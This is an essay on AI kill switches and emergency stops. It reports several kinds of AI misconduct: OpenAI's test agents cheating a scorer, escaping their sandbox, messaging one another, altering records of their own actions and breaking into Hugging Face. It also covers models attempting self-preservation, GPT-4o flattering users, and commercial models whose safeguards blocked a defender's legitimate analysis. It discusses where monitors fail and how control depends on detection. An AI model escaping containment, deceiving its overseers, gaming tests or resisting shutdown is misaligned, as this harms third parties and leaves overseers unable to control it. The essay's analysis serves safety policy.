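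DORA has repeatedly found that speed and reliability tend to go together in software teams. In 2019, the best-performing group released software 208 times as often as the worst, and its changes failed one-seventh as often. The pattern was less clear in 2024.

| Group in 2024 | How often it released | Changes that failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
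| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The elite group did best on every measure and the low group did worst. But the high group released more often than the medium group and had twice its failure rate, so releasing faster does not always make software more reliable. DORA's 2025 report also associated greater use of AI with faster delivery but less stable software.

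The surveys can't show that quick recovery causes frequent releases. DORA recruits volunteers, largely through industry networks, and relies on what they say about their own teams. Some teams may release often and make few mistakes because their engineers are skilled. Teams whose software could injure someone may have to release slowly. Small changes are also easier to check than large ones, which could reduce failures even if nobody used a rollback.

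Still, the results are a better fit for the argument that kill switches make deployment possible than for the idea that every safeguard slows work down. They apply mainly to minor faults that a company can notice and correct quickly, because a "failure" in these surveys is usually an outage or a broken feature.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had begun releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them, agreed with poor ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions.

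On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, stayed available throughout. Without an older version to return to, OpenAI would have had to leave the faulty one running or withdraw the model.

OpenAI later said it had tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was misleading, because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. It had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which the company thought had contributed to the problem.

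The case shows that a developer can withdraw a faulty model without stopping its service. It is weaker evidence that this ability speeds up deployment, because OpenAI has not said it would have released the update later, or to fewer people, if it had been unable to roll it back. The rollback also could not reverse any decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

### Where AI is harder to stop

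A fault in an AI model can be harder to detect than Knight's, which was obvious once someone looked at the number of trades. It may appear only in the content of the model's conversations, and people may disagree about whether it is a fault. OpenAI took about three days to decide that its update was bad enough to withdraw. An automatic trigger needs something it can measure. Stock exchanges use a 7% fall in the S&P 500 to halt trading, but nobody has an equivalent measure for flattery or deception.

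Share trading can also be stopped at an exchange. Every order has to reach one, and the exchange can cancel a firm's orders if the firm cannot. An AI agent can act through thousands of websites and services, and no single operator can see everything it does. Faulty trading software also doesn't try to get round its controls, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing them.

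Rollback also depends on the owner controlling every copy. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it.

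## What a stop needs in order to prevent harm

Knight Capital controlled the servers that ran its faulty program and could have disconnected them at any time. It lost $460 million because staff missed the warnings, searched for the fault while trading continued, and then made it worse. A stop prevents harm only if:

1. a person or a program notices the danger in time;
2. someone with the power to act decides to stop the system;
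3. the stop works;
4. the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, ends up in a safe state.

A switch that stays in service for years must also cause few enough false stops that people leave it connected.

The first four conditions must all hold, so their chances multiply. If each holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, a stop prevents harm in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of emergencies. A switch that never failed would raise this only to 73%. If monitoring detects half of the dangers, the figure falls to 36%, and a perfect switch would add only four percentage points. A law that only requires developers to have a switch makes the third condition more likely to hold, but that condition may not be the weakest.

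### How OpenAI missed its agents' attack

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so that the company could measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in an internal service meant only to supply software, and used the same service to reach the internet.

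Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program.

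The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how long the activity continued.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw signs of both, but the leaders of the later response did not grasp their importance |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
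| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, tightened access and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack |
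| 23–29 July | | OpenAI reported the models shut down, then found one more copy running |

OpenAI ran these tests on computers it controlled, so it could have stopped them at any time. On 27 June it had noticed a problem and traced it to the right test, but staff decided to let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because the agents were supposed to be hacking. An alarm meant to catch hackers will often go off during a test of hacking skill, and staff may learn to expect it.

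OpenAI also failed to recognise the break-in as its own agents' work when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not discover its own involvement until three days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack before the developer knew about it. It had no control over the models or the servers running them, but it could fix the weaknesses in its own systems and cancel the stolen credentials. Activity had already fallen on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, so it is unclear how much further the agents would have gone if those runs had continued.

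Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act quickly cited the incident. According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu said such attacks made the bill more urgent, and Anthropic and Meta had since had their own incidents during cybersecurity tests. He also said the bill wouldn't slow model development, because the power to stop a model would matter "after you complete your model". But developers need a working stop well before a model has customers. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the bill excludes structured testing.

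### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, introduced after the attack, makes pausing the default, but only for the most severe alerts. The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the alert. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its AI monitors finding something worrying, so a pause could come an hour after the finding.

On 27 June, staff could let the test run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have to show that the test was safe before letting it continue. This is sensible when a needless pause costs much less than a missed attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the attack. If, for example, a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and a real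 attack costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.5% ($50,000 ÷ $10,000,000).

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI said this after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Stopping the agents within an hour would have been fast enough in this case, because they took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, but an hour would be far too slow for a fault like Knight's.

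OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't answer an alert, and eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would save time but give people less chance to catch a false alarm first.

A rule for responding to alerts doesn't help if the monitor misses the danger. Axios describes a test of the monitoring Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Over ten trials, the monitors missed 20 of the 40 simulated attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't predict how often monitors miss real ones, and its newer systems may do better. The results still show that detection was a serious weakness at a leading developer this year.

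Detection also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI said its new controls, which include much more monitoring, would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. It paused some training for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The attack was only one reason. OpenAI had also decided that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk. The command that stops a model may take almost no computing, but the monitoring needed to use it in time can take a noticeable share of a developer's computers. People may disagree about how much of a burden kill switches are because some count only the command and others include the monitoring.

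### Making sure that everything stops

By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every copy of the family of models behind the attack, but it didn't find the last one, a version that had been handling little traffic, until 29 July. The delay occurred even though the company owned all the machines and had every reason to be thorough. To stop a model quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is running, including research versions that few people use.

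A stopping device can also fail without anyone noticing until an emergency. Oil refineries have shutdown valves that may stay open for years, and a valve that never moves can stick. Operators test some of these valves by closing them partway, which checks that they can still move while the plant keeps running. AI developers could do something similar by shutting down one group of servers and checking whether every copy of the model running there stops.

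Unlike machinery, an AI system might work against its operators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI models have attempted to preserve themselves in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances. Developers are trying to prevent this partly through the rules they set for their models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules prohibit its models from resisting shutdown, and that Microsoft proposed a similar rule in September. Training a model to accept shutdown is useful, but the switch should still work if the training fails.

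The July agents were not a hard test of this. Some altered the records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not human supervisors. An international scientific panel concluded in September that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. *Who Can Say No?* agrees, and the evidence supports this view because the agents that OpenAI eventually stopped were focused mostly on a test score.

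### The Fukushima reactors shut down and still melted

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station shut down automatically. Control rods entered their cores and ended the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but all three cores melted over the next few days.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it stops because the radioactive material already in its fuel continues to decay. A common approximation gives this decay heat as a share of full power:

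0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of operation, decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. In one of Fukushima's larger reactors, that 0.5% was about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 15 tonnes of water an hour.

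The earthquake had cut the power lines to the station, so diesel generators started up to run the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Some cooling continued for a while on batteries and steam, but without a lasting supply of cooling water the fuel overheated. The stop had worked, and it helped, because a reactor at full power would have melted far sooner.

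Fukushima Daini, a second power station about 12 kilometres away, had four reactors running, which also shut down automatically. The tsunami damaged much of their cooling equipment too, but one outside power line survived, and workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable to bring electricity to the pumps that still worked. All four reactors were cold and stable within four days. The two stations had much the same shutdown system but differed in whether they could keep cooling the fuel afterwards.

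In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of running. Since the late 1990s it has usually had none. Operators improved maintenance and training and changed tests and settings that had been shutting down healthy reactors, but they left the shutdown systems in place. With fewer shutdowns, safety depended less often on the backup cooling.

Electricity output rose over the same period. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90% in recent years. Between 1990 and 2019 their total output grew by about 40%, even though the number of reactors fell. This shows that an industry can keep a powerful emergency stop and still become more productive.

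Fewer false stops explain only a little of that growth. If each unplanned shutdown lasted two days, seven would take up 14 days, about 4% of a year. Refuelling breaks shrank from about three months to about one, which contributed much more. The larger benefit of having few false stops may be that nobody has a strong reason to weaken the shutdown system.

### When a stopped car is in the wrong place

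Whether a driverless car can stop safely where it is depends on the traffic around it. Stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash, so designers often program the car to pull over first.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began moving the car out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again.

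Pulling over would have been reasonable after many minor crashes. Here, staying where it first stopped would have been safer, but the car moved because its software had misclassified the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then grounded its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The bad stop was one of several causes of Cruise's failure, and it did more to end deployment than to enable it.

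Stopping can also be safe for one car but cause problems when hundreds do it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 San Francisco customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo said its cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. So many cars asked for help at once that the answers came slowly, and some cars waited in junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

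Each car was following a cautious rule that depended on a person being available to answer. Someone was available on ordinary days, but not when the whole city needed help at once. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly depends on staff being available. If a fault triggered hundreds of severe alerts at once, staff might not have time to investigate each one, although the rule would at least require them to pause what they couldn't check.

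Waymo's next problem called for a narrower response. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week. The ban is a good example of a graduated response because it covered the kind of road where the fault had appeared, and most passengers could still make their journeys by a slower route. An AI developer could similarly disable a model's ability to control a computer while leaving it able to answer questions, if the developer had built the two functions so that one could run without the other.

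### What takes over when AI stops

Some organisations will need a fallback system to take over the work when the AI stops. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. A firm that uses a model to draft advertisements may plan to wait until the model is running again, but hospitals and electricity companies often can't wait.

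Two cyberattacks in May 2021 show that a precautionary stop can itself cause harm. Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut its pipeline for five days after criminals attacked its office computers, to keep the attack from reaching the equipment that ran the pipeline. Drivers rushed to buy petrol and many filling stations ran dry. A week after Colonial's shutdown began, Ireland's health service turned off all its computer systems to contain another attack. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to recover fully. Both organisations may have been right to stop, since the attacks could have spread, but patients and drivers suffered because there was no adequate replacement for what had been turned off.

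The right fallback depends on the work the AI agent does. Stopping a hospital's agent in the middle of ordering medicine could leave staff unsure whether a patient has received a dose. The hospital needs a record of what the agent has finished and enough pharmacists to do the rest. An electricity company has less time, because the supply of power must match demand from second to second. If an agent that adjusts power stations stops, its last settings may be safe for a few minutes, but then an older control program or a human operator has to take over.

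People are a common fallback when an AI system is stopped, but they lose skills they don't use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a clinical study of doctors who had begun using AI to help find tumours. Three months later, their detection rate without AI had dropped by about six percentage points. One study can't show that this happens throughout medicine, but it does suggest that a hospital should make staff practise without AI if it expects them to take over in an emergency.

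A sudden handover makes the task harder for the person taking over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots misread the situation and lost control. All 228 people on board died. An AI agent that stops without explaining what it was doing could leave a doctor or grid operator similarly confused.

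Hugging Face needed a fallback for its cyber defence during the July attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. After this false stop, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

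The company recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. It says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But that experience does complicate the case for kill switches. A downloaded model is a dependable backup partly because its developer can't switch it off, and attackers can rely on it for the same reason.

Fallbacks also reduce the savings that make AI attractive. In the earlier example, a company with a 5% chance of a serious fault gained $60,000 on average by deploying AI with a kill switch. If it also had to spend more than $60,000 on staff who could take over, deployment would no longer be worthwhile. For critical services, the fallback may therefore cost more than the kill switch itself.

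### Why people disconnect safety devices

In a refinery's emergency shutdown system, sensors measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, a computer compares the readings with fixed limits, and valves cut off fuel or chemicals if a reading is too high. Engineers keep this system separate from the computer that normally runs the plant, so that a single fault is less likely to disable both.

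A faulty sensor can stop a healthy plant. The owner loses production, and restarting is dangerous. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. Engineers therefore try to avoid false stops without missing real emergencies, often by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of days, and that the sensors fail independently.

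| What triggers a shutdown | Real dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 3 or 4 a year |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | About 7 a year |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | One every 27 years |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | One every 9 years |

With two sensors, an engineer has to accept either more false stops or more missed dangers than with one. With three sensors and a two-to-one vote, both errors become much rarer than with a single sensor. An AI developer could combine monitors in the same way, but three copies of one monitoring model would probably make the same mistakes. The developer would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning, its network traffic and its use of credentials.

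Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. If a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and one is dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day and an average of 0.9 real ones. If staff spend 30 minutes on each alarm, the reviews will take about 50 hours a day. Staff will probably soon start to dismiss alarms quickly or ask someone to make the monitor less sensitive.

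People have done this with devices that protected their own lives. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, its chief electronics technician told investigators that the general alarm had not been set to sound automatically. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night.

Bypassing safety stops is common in factories. Many machines have a guard that stops the machine when a worker opens it. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Germany's association of industrial accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The estimate comes from a survey of safety specialists rather than a count of machines, and it covers only one industry.

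Workers often had practical reasons for bypassing guards. A guard that stops a machine when opened may work well during normal production but prevent workers from watching the machine while they adjust it or look for a fault. The stop is not technically an error, but the worker sees it as a needless interruption. The study recommended that designers compare each task with and without the guard and remove the reasons for bypassing it. For example, a machine might have a special setting that lets a worker watch it run slowly with the guard open.

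AI developers can apply the same idea by making the first response to a doubtful alarm as small as possible. If a monitor pauses one action while the rest of the work continues, a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. If it shuts down every agent in a company, staff will want the monitor removed after two or three false alarms. Several coding agents already let programmers turn off the prompts that ask for approval before the agent acts. A programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has an obvious reason to turn them off, but then no one is asked to approve a dangerous action either.

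## Whether a trusted switch leads people to take more risk

If a kill switch persuades companies to deploy more AI, total harm could rise even though each system becomes safer. Total expected harm depends on two numbers:

total harm = deployments × expected harm per deployment

A working switch lowers the harm per deployment, but if the enabling argument is right, it also raises the number of deployments. If a switch halves the harm per deployment and companies respond by deploying three times as much, total harm rises by 50%.

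| | Without a switch | With a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 300 |
| Expected harm per deployment | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total expected harm | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Total benefit | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Benefit minus harm | $800,000 | $2,700,000 |

If a switch halves the harm from each unit of deployment and deployment triples, total harm rises by half while benefits triple. If deployment only doubled, total harm would stay the same. With a switch that prevented 90% of the harm, deployment could grow tenfold without increasing total harm.

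### When more harm is an acceptable price

In this example, the extra $100,000 of harm comes with $2 million of extra benefit, so the companies could compensate everyone they harmed and still be far ahead. The trade would be even better if the AI replaced something more dangerous, such as a careless human driver.

The trade is worse if the companies keep the benefits and other people bear the harm. It may also be worse than it appears in the table, because the new deployments could be riskier than the old ones. For example, an agent that orders medicines might do more harm, even with a switch, than an agent that drafts advertisements without one.

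Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing one. With 100 deployments, the total chance is about 1% a year. If a switch halves the chance per deployment but the number of deployments triples, the total rises to about 1.5% a year. Over 50 years, this raises the chance of such a catastrophe from 39% to 53%.

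The average wait for a catastrophe also falls, from 100 years to 67. If a catastrophe ended only AI's benefits, the change might still be worthwhile, since three times the benefit each year for two-thirds as long is twice the total. But a catastrophe would also end everything else people value. If that is worth ten times AI's original benefits, the expected total falls by about a fifth.

A switch might not even halve the risk of catastrophe, because it does little to stop harm that happens all at once. If it stopped ordinary faults but left the chance of catastrophe per deployment unchanged, tripling deployment would triple the total chance, even though the accident figures could improve for years.

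### What drivers did with safer cars

A safety device can lead people to use a technology more or to use it less carefully. A taxi company that fits better brakes might buy more taxis, or its drivers might follow other cars more closely. The second response is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety device makes an activity seem safer. Most of the evidence on it comes from research on road safety.

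The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that safety measures lead people to take more risk. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) examined the American rules of the 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features in new cars. According to a review of the research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the rules. He found that the rules had not reduced the overall death rate. Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

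Other economists soon found a smaller effect. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and accounted for factors such as car weight and the amount of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no sign that drivers had offset the benefits. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said the continuing debate was about the size of the response in particular cases.

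Even a partial response can shift harm to people the device doesn't protect. Vrolix describes an analysis of Britain's 1983 seat-belt law that estimated casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. The researchers suspected the law contributed to these increases but were cautious about blaming it. If they were right, the law made drivers safer but put pedestrians and cyclists in more danger.

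Most of these studies compare whole populations, so other changes could explain the results. A study in Munich avoided much of this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe it in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

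The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and stayed in their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl found six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

The harm the brakes did or prevented depends on how severe the accidents were as well as how many there were. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the crashes the brakes apparently caused in Munich were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests that total harm fell. Evans worked for General Motors, which sold cars with antilock brakes, but his point is sound. The drivers seem to have lost part of the safety gain by driving faster and kept the rest.

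Later tests of antilock brakes gave conflicting results on whether drivers change their behaviour. Vrolix reports that Oslo taxis with the brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. But when NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lent people cars with antilock brakes for one month and without them for another, it found no significant difference in how they drove. Its separate study of vehicle speeds also found no sign that drivers with antilock brakes took more risk.

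Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers were trading safety for speed. This is weak evidence. They estimated that airbags reduced the chance of an injury by 20%, but with a standard error of 25%, so the true effect could have been a large benefit or none. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with a clearly visible injury or worse.

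People probably do respond to some safety devices by taking more risk, which usually offsets only part of the devices' benefit. The amount matters for a kill switch because even a small increase in risk-taking could cancel the benefit of a switch that seldom works.

### Whether developers would do the same

The researcher Hedlund, as summarised by Vrolix, proposed that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it.

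Managers at an AI developer meet these conditions better than most drivers do. They know that they have a switch, they may believe that it reduces their losses, and they can earn more by releasing models sooner. They can act on this only as far as regulators and customers allow. The argument that kill switches make deployment possible relies on this kind of response. If companies ignored the switch when deciding what to deploy, they would keep the whole safety gain, but the switch wouldn't increase deployment.

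Ordinary staff may respond less to a trusted switch than managers do. The Oslo researchers concluded that drivers compensated more for antilock brakes, which help prevent accidents, than for airbags, which reduce injuries. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working, but an airbag does nothing until they crash. Staff likewise don't see a full shutdown on a normal day, but an automatic monitor that regularly catches mistakes could lead them to check an agent's work less carefully.

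Vrolix describes a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. When the system failed, four of the 12 drivers hit the car ahead. A monitoring team that has come to rely on automatic shutdown could be just as slow to take over.

OpenAI's hacking tests may be an example from AI. The tests had a sensible purpose, but the company ran agents without their usual safeguards, and its trust in the sandbox to contain them apparently made those safeguards easier to remove.

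The danger is greatest when people overestimate how well a switch works. Companies decide how much to deploy based on how effective they think the switch is, but its actual effectiveness determines how much harm it prevents. In the earlier example, if companies tripled deployment because they trusted a switch that turned out to be useless, total harm would triple too. A public test that exposed a weak switch might slow deployment, but it would prevent this mistake.

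### The climber and the chalk

In the 2024 paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make AI more dangerous even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall, and who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the fall will be worse.

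They apply this reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. They define this as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

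It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. For example, if the damage an AI system can do doubles every year, a measure that delayed the first failure by three years would make it eight times as bad. To reduce the expected damage overall, the measure would also have to cut either the damage from the failure or the chance of it ever happening by more than seven-eighths.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three main replies. The first is that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, including devices that cut off power, and that near-perfect safety requires much more precision than destruction does. The second is that the world will learn from the first failure, but they answer that the same argument applies to the next climb. The third is that AI's benefits will outweigh that failure, which they consider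 too uncertain to rely on.

The reply most relevant to kill switches is that people can limit the harm from an AI failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would prevent a final catastrophe, and they warn that such measures might change when AI fails. But in their analogy of a rock climber, they accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb and also grab them as she fell.

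A kill switch that works on powerful AI limits the damage when something goes wrong. A switch that stops only weak AI could prevent a series of small disasters and so let developers continue until they build a system it can't stop.

Using a switch can also make developers more cautious, as when OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. A climber who slips, catches a handle and climbs down learns from the slip without a serious fall. Learning is therefore more likely to offset extra risk-taking with kill switches than with chalk, provided that developers respond to the warning.

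The third premise also conflicts with the burden argument. If a shutdown mandate slows AI development, AI may be less powerful when it first fails. An opponent therefore can't easily argue both that mandates hold developers back and that they let AI grow until it is more dangerous.

The first premise is also doubtful. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say it is implausible to be completely sure of an AI Armageddon. If disaster is avoidable, a delay gives people valuable time to find a way to avoid it.

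### Racing with better brakes

Competition can lead people to offset more of a safety gain by taking more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety improvements in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers who used safer equipment to go faster had an advantage over those who didn't.

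The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have modelled this problem for AI. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers whether a cheap and widely shared safety breakthrough would always make AI safer, since developers might use part of the improvement to compete harder. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough on its own.

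A simplified example shows how this could happen with a kill switch. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 300 in a disaster. Rushing raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20. Without a switch, rushing also raises its chance of causing a disaster from 4% to 14%, which adds 30 to its expected loss, so both developers are careful.

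| Switch | Disaster risk from a careful developer | Disaster risk from a rushing developer | What both choose | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 14% | Care | About 8% |
| Prevents half of disasters | 2% | 7% | Rushing | About 14% |
| Prevents 90% of disasters | 0.4% | 1.4% | Rushing | About 3% |

With the mediocre switch, the expected loss from rushing falls from 30 to 15, which is less than the gain of 20. Both developers rush, neither gains an advantage, and the total risk nearly doubles. With the excellent switch they still rush, but the risk falls. So whether a switch makes a race safer can depend on how good it is.

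In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Lowering the risk could therefore remove a reason for firms to hold back. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

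These models assume that competitors respond to incentives, which has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a developer's position in the race may matter as well as its general attitude to risk, though a game can't show how a real AI company would behave.

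One way to keep more of the safety gain is to change what competitors can earn by rushing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager wrote with Jensen and Emery-Xu, finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can discourage its rivals from competing dangerously. It also suggests studying contracts that offer cheaper computing to developers who commit to a certain level of safety. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a switch but provide no such subsidies or contracts. Companies would remain free to decide how much to deploy until an incident occurred, so they could offset some or all of the safety gain by moving faster.

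## If a shutdown capability pays, why require it by law?

The argument that kill switches make deployment possible seems to undermine the bill Beall was supporting. He predicted that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers from those who can't. If so, developers will build kill switches without a law, and a mandate will add little except paperwork. If he is wrong, a mandate will make companies pay for something their customers don't value.

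Supporters of a mandate can resolve this dilemma if some switches are worth more to the public than to the companies that would pay for them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in the statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Even if most developers build good switches because it pays, one without a good switch could still cause a disaster.

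### What companies have built without a mandate

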